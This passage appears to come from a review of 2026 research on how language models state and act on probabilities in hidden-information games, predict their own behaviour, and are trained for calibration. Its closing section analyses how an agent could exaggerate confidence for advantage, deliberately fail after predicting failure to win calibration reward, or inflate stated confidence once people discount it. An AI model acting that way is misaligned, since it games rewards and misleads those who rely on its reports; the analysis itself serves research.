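A stated probability matters most when an agent acts on it. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested such probabilities with a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The opponent never saw these probabilities, and the game's log later showed which piece was actually royal.

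Joshi looked at captures in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. If the model had been calibrated, at least half of these captures should have won the game, but only 1 of 62 did across two batches of games. Over all its captures, the model's Brier score was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 for a forecaster who gave every remaining enemy piece the same chance. Nearly all of the difference came from the high-confidence captures.

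Captures are an unusual sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But Gemini's beliefs were also worse than equal chances when Joshi scored every turn except those in the opening, where the answer follows from the rules.

The task may have been impossible to do well. All the games were against one fixed program that didn't model the language model's beliefs and made its secret transfers at nearly random times. No predictor that Joshi tested, not even one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably did better than assigning equal chances to every possibility. A good forecaster would therefore have expressed great uncertainty, but Gemini claimed to know where the royal piece was.

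The other models made fewer confident captures, and more of them were right:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer responses allowed | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

These samples are too small to rank the models in between. Joshi also cites a separate benchmark in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration of 15 models, so the result of 1 in 62 is probably not typical.

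Winning can hide such errors. In one game, Gemini gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, so Gemini won.

### Internal beliefs, stated beliefs and actions

A language model's internal activations may contain more accurate information about an opponent than its statements do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B using *linear probes*. These are simple formulas trained to estimate a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, from a model's activations. In four of five tests, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' statements.

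The models also made poor use of this information. In repeated two-action games, a player who best-responded to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. Llama would have gained 96% of the possible improvement over its actual play this way. Best-responding to the models' stated beliefs would also have improved on their play.

It is less clear that the models believed what the probes found. The opponent in these games chose actions with fixed probabilities, so counting its past actions is nearly enough to predict it. Sobotka and colleagues found that a formula trained directly on the game history did almost as well as the probe. The payoff comparison therefore shows that the models failed to use evidence they had been given, but not that they had already worked out the answer. The probes are more informative about harder questions, such as the game's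 equilibrium, where a formula trained on the raw information did little better than chance.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the internal estimates influence actions by altering the activations to represent a different opponent strategy. In the two-action games, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed actions much more but did not consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5.4 did benefit from beliefs in its prompt, but those beliefs were exactly correct, and GPT-5.4 is a different model playing a different game.

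*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared stated beliefs with actions in three smaller models, versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including simple poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the researchers computed what a player should believe about the hidden information if the opponent followed an equilibrium strategy. By this standard, the models' stated beliefs assigned 25% to 29% of their probability to the wrong possibilities. The standard is exact for only one of the four opponents, because the other three did not follow that strategy.

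The models' actions had little to do with the beliefs they stated. They chose a best response to their own stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model always took the same action, although the equilibrium strategy was to vary it. Kingston and colleagues asked for the belief separately, after the action and with a different description of the opponent, so a model might have acted on a belief it never stated.

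Reasoning for longer does not always correct a mistaken belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) analyses 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each opponent type. As a game went on, the model became more confident whether or not it was right.

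The model had particular trouble with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In almost half the rounds against it, the model ended with the wrong type, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Once both players had been defecting for a while, tit-for-tat looked like an opponent who always defects. The model kept defecting, so tit-for-tat never returned to the cooperation that would have corrected the model's belief. The model was also given only the last ten rounds, which sometimes made the two types impossible to tell apart.

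A wrong belief did no harm against an opponent who chose at random. The model identified this type only 26% of the time but gave the best action a probability of 87%, because defecting is best against anyone who doesn't react.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

An agent might judge its predictions better if it had special insight into its own reliability. Researchers have tested this mostly on tasks without an opponent. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer an exam question correctly. When they saw only the question, the two models predicted Llama's successes about equally well, and Qwen's about equally well too. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material.

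Training on other models' past results gave better-calibrated confidence in a model's answers than asking the model itself. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the successes and failures of eight models, then had it judge the answers of the larger Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight. Its confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. These results are for question answering. A further test covered database queries, but neither covered forecasts of other agents.

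Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations that measure, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, or lies under pressure. A model's prediction scored well if it identified the situations in which the behaviour was more common. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

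| Information given | Model about itself | Same model about AI agents in general | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's past behaviour | 0.19 | – | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In the first and last rows, the outside source is the average of other models' predictions about themselves. In the middle row, it is Claude Sonnet 4, which read the model's record. Both sources did better than the model itself, without access to its internal workings.

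The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53. Like the students who predicted their roommates, models predicting themselves would have done better to start from how others usually behave. Their predictions were also biased in their own favour. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

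The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed from that of other models. In some evaluations the models differed little, since the same exam subjects were difficult for nearly all of them. In others, such as those in which a model uses tools to serve customers, behaviour varied much more between models, but self-predictions were still weak.

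If one of these models tried to predict a copy of itself by asking itself what it would do, the answer would be a poor guide, although none of these evaluations was a game against an opponent. Running a copy in exactly the same situation would be much better. A similar situation may not be enough, since Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only 0.14 when they observed a model in newly written scenarios of the same kind.

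Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, using records of that behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### Training confidence on outcomes

Training can improve a model's stated confidence in its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks that take many steps. At each step, the model stated the probability c that it would eventually complete the task, and received a reward of

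1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that can't affect the outcome earns the most on average by reporting its true probability of success. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 42 percentage points to less than 12.

The model mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail. Hathidara found that successful and failed attempts at the same task were much harder to tell apart. An agent with this kind of confidence can identify when to ask for help with a difficult task but may not detect that its current attempt is going wrong.

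The same limitation could appear in games. An agent trained in this way might learn that recursive reasoners are hard to predict, but not which of its forecasts about them are wrong. Hathidara's experiments had no opponents, so they don't show whether this happens. Xie and colleagues did train on opponents' probabilities, and the benefit was smaller when the model had to infer what kind of opponent it faced.

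### Reasons to misstate confidence

An agent's stated forecast may be wrong by mistake, but the agent may also have reasons to report something other than what it believes. Krawczyk and Wilamowski had bridge players write their forecasts privately, because a player who announced one would reveal how strong her cards were. In matching pennies, a matcher who announces that she expects Heads gives her opponent a reason to play Tails.

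An agent can also gain by exaggerating its confidence. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver should go straight only if she is at least 90% sure that the other will swerve. If she can convince him that she is that sure, he should expect her to go straight and therefore swerve. This gives her a reason to claim 90% confidence whatever she believes. In the game experiments above, the opponents never saw the models' stated beliefs, so the results don't show whether a model would exaggerate to gain an advantage.

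Rewarding accuracy doesn't always solve the problem, because a player paid for accurate forecasts could predict failure and then play badly on purpose. Krawczyk and Wilamowski, who raise this possibility, considered it unlikely in a tournament, where players want to win and have partners to answer to.

A trained agent has only the incentives its designers give it. In Hathidara's training on live tasks, the agent also earned 1 for completing the task. Ignoring some smaller terms, an agent that tries, succeeds with probability p and honestly reports c = p expects a total reward of

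p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

An agent that predicts certain failure and then fails on purpose scores 1. Trying always scores higher, but if the chance of success, p, is 10%, the advantage is only 0.01. If accuracy counted twice as much as success, failing on purpose would score higher whenever p was below one half.

Training can distort stated confidence even when the agent has nothing to gain in the game. Joshi cites research showing that the reward models used to train chatbots tend to give confident answers higher scores regardless of quality. The flattering self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found may have a similar cause, although their experiments don't identify it.

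One way to check stated confidence is to offer a bet. In their fifth study, Dunning and colleagues let participants gamble either on their own prediction or on a simple chance event, and their choices supported the confidence they had stated. But Krawczyk and Wilamowski describe an earlier experiment in which American participants were even more overconfident when they bet on their answers than when they stated a probability. Joshi cites work in which language models' bets and other actions often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately.

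Someone who relies on an agent's stated confidence can also adjust it to fit the agent's record, as Roush's rule does for one's own confidence. This corrects consistent exaggeration whatever its cause, and may not need much data. Xiao and colleagues adjusted their model to a new set of questions using 5% of the available examples. But the correction assumes that the agent keeps reporting its confidence in the same way. An agent that benefits from people's trust can start saying 99% if it learns that they treat its 90% as 60%.
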